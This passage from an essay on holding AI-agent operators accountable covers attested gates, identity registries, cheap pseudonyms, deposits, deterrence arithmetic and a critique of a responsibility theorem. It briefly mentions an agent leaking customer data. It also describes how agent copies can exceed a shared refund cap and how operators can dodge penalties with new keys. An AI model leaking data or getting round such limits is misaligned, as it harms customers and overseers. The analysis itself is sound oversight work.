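The design protects an operator from its agent. The payment company could rely on the design only if the gate ran in an attested TEE, because otherwise the shop could switch the gate off.

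How well a commitment survives a change depends on what the shop committed to:

| Change | "We run this program and model" | "This gate enforces the rule" | "We pay if the agent breaks the rule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New memory | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| New tool | Survives, but may miss the tool | Survives if the gate covers the tool | Survives |
| Fine-tuning or a new model version | Lapses | Survives | Survives |
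| Second copy of the agent | Survives for identical copies | Survives for copies behind the gate | Survives if the contract covers all copies |

Copying an agent can defeat a rule that limits a total. Two copies of the refund agent, each with its own 500-euro daily cap, can give away 1,000 euros a day. A VET identifier doesn't prevent this, because it describes a configuration that any number of machines can run. Keeping the total within 500 euros requires one counter shared by all copies.

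### What a breach can cost

Once the payment company has evidence of a breach, its quickest response is to revoke the agent's credentials. This stops the agent's next request if servers check for revocation, but it doesn't recover any money.

A deposit can compensate the company for losses without a lawsuit, but only up to the amount deposited. The shop also can't use that money in the meantime, which is a burden for a small business.

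Contract liability can reach the shop's other assets. A court can also consider questions no program could settle, such as whether a message misled Elena. But lawsuits are slow, and the company has to know whom to sue and in which country. An identity check like the one in Binding Agent ID would help if someone could reveal the person behind the ID after a dispute.

Losing its reputation can cost the shop more than any deposit if other companies hear about the breach and refuse to deal with the shop. This penalty doesn't require a court, but other companies must be able to recognise the shop's agent when it comes back.

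Revocation and reputation attach to an identity, so the shop may be able to escape them just by using a new key. A new key doesn't recover a deposit, which someone else already holds, or release the shop from a contract.

### The cost of cheap names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem in online communities. In its model, strangers meet in pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

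If names are permanent, players can enforce the norm by cheating anyone who broke it in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 point in that round but, if they accept the punishment, ends up 2 points worse off in the next, because they lose 1 point instead of gaining 1. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average if the player has at least an even chance of still being there for the next round.

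If agents can change their names at will, a cheater can return as a newcomer, meet another cooperative partner and get 2 points every round. In theory, the others could deter everyone from cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating forever after a single offence. In practice, one troublemaker or one accidental offence would end all cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group with a small but steady rate of mistakes or malice, no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built up a good record. The payment company could do this by delaying a new agent's refunds for its first three months. Honest new shops would suffer along with the cheats, which is the social cost in the paper's title.

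Entry fees would let the company trust newcomers immediately but would keep out shops that expect to earn little. A third option is to give each person one certificate per community, under a name that nobody can trace to the person and that the person can't replace. This preserves privacy but requires an issuer that can recognise people who apply twice.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes counting devices instead of people. The registry would permanently link each security chip or USB security key to one identity, so 100 hardware-backed identities would need 100 devices. An identity could have several devices, so it would survive if one broke. The registry could disable a device but never delete the identity or its history. The proposal is an internet-draft that expired on 24 November 2026. Drake's firm, 1id.com, issues such identities.

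Drake argues that this makes large-scale identity fraud "economically infeasible". It would hinder someone who wants a million identities, but a shop that needs one new identity only has to buy one USB key. Anyone with an internet domain can also run a separate registry, and the same device can have a different identity in each. Comparing device fingerprints across registries would reveal this, but the shared index it requires depends on a governing body that the draft leaves others to set up.

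The registry also admits agents that have only a software key, at its lowest trust level. The payment company would have to refuse these agents or make them pay dues. Because the link between a chip and an agent's identity is permanent, someone who buys a used server may find that its chip is already tied to another agent.

### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose the shop could earn 8,000 euros by sending customer data to an unlisted advertising firm, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the payment company could prove it. A shop that cares only about money will break the rule if

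G > p × L

where G is the gain, p is the chance of proof and L is the loss after a proved breach. Here L has to be at least 20,000 euros to deter it.

The shop earns 1,000 euros a month through its account with the payment company and expects to keep the account for another two years. If it could never open another, a proved breach would cost it 24,000 euros. The other rows assume that it can return under a new key:

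| What the shop loses after a proved breach | Loss | Expected loss | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its account, permanently | €24,000 | €9,600 | No |
| Its old key, which it replaces for free | €0 | €0 | Yes |
| Its old key, and €50 for a new security device | €50 | €20 | Yes |
| The same, plus three months' profit in dues | €3,050 | €1,220 | Yes |
| The same, plus a €10,000 deposit | €13,050 | €5,220 | Yes |
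| The same, plus a €15,000 claim with a 50% chance of payment | €20,550 | €8,220 | No |

Hardware registration hardly affects this shop unless the payment company also makes new agents pay dues. If the key is replaceable, deterring the breach requires the dues, the deposit and the lawsuit together. Even with the price of the device added, the expected loss exceeds the gain by only 220 euros.

Better evidence would have a larger effect. If a complete record raised the chance of proof to 80 per cent, the expected loss would be 10,440 euros, and the device, dues and deposit would be enough. If the data left through an unrecorded channel, the chance of proof might be 1 per cent, and the shop would need to have 800,000 euros at stake.

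Maria's firm gained nothing from its agent's breach, so this calculation doesn't apply to it. But penalties can also give an operator a reason to take precautions. Suppose a firewall costs the shop 1,500 euros a year and reduces the yearly chance of an accidental leak from 30 to 5 per cent. Under the penalties in the last row, the firewall saves the shop an expected 2,055 euros a year and is worth buying. Without the threat of a lawsuit, the expected saving is only 1,305 euros, and the shop would do better to take the risk.

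### The Accountability Horizon

All of this assumes that the payment company can hold someone responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that this becomes impossible for some groups of people and AI agents. Their theorem concerns groups whose members influence one another in a loop. For example, one model diagnoses a patient, a second recommends a treatment to a doctor, and the doctor's notes go back to the first. It sets four requirements for dividing responsibility fairly:

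1. Only those who affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given the outcome in advance, knowing their own action and the information they had.
3. At least one person or agent has more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 100 per cent.

Each AI agent gets an autonomy score, which is the share of its actions that fall outside human approval multiplied by the share of its beliefs that its human supervisor couldn't infer. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes of the loop, no member's foresight can exceed 1 − Λ. By the second requirement, the shares in a loop of k members then add up to at most

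k × (1 − Λ)

If this is less than 1, the fourth requirement fails. That happens when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/k. For a loop of three, this threshold is two-thirds.

In the paper's hospital example, the two models score 0.255 and 0.175. The shares of responsibility can total up to 3 × 0.825 = 2.475, so the theorem doesn't prevent all the responsibility from being assigned. In an invented group of traders and trading agents whose lowest score is 0.7, the shares can total at most 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The theorem doesn't apply to groups without a loop.

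The final step follows from the premises, but the premises are weak. Suppose one person, acting alone, knowingly does something with a 10 per cent chance of injuring a passer-by, and the injury happens. The second requirement limits her share to 10 per cent, while the fourth requires it to be 100. The requirements therefore conflict even when no AI or loop is involved. The example also undermines the paper's claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold, because the proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 100 per cent.

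The limit on foresight has a separate flaw, because its final formula omits the outcome's base rate, which an appendix includes in an intermediate step. If an outcome happens 95 per cent of the time, anyone can predict it with 95 per cent confidence without knowing anything about the agents. Results from a simulation of 3,000 artificial groups matched the theorem, but the simulation used the same formulas, and Tibebu and Shemtaga present it only as a check of internal consistency.

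The second requirement is also stricter than legal practice. Courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, a doctrine the paper cites as a precedent for shared accountability. The shop can also agree in advance to pay for any breach by its agent, even one it couldn't have foreseen, much as an insurer covers fires it can't predict. If the shop can't predict its agent's behaviour well, it should limit the agent's authority so that it can afford the worst case.
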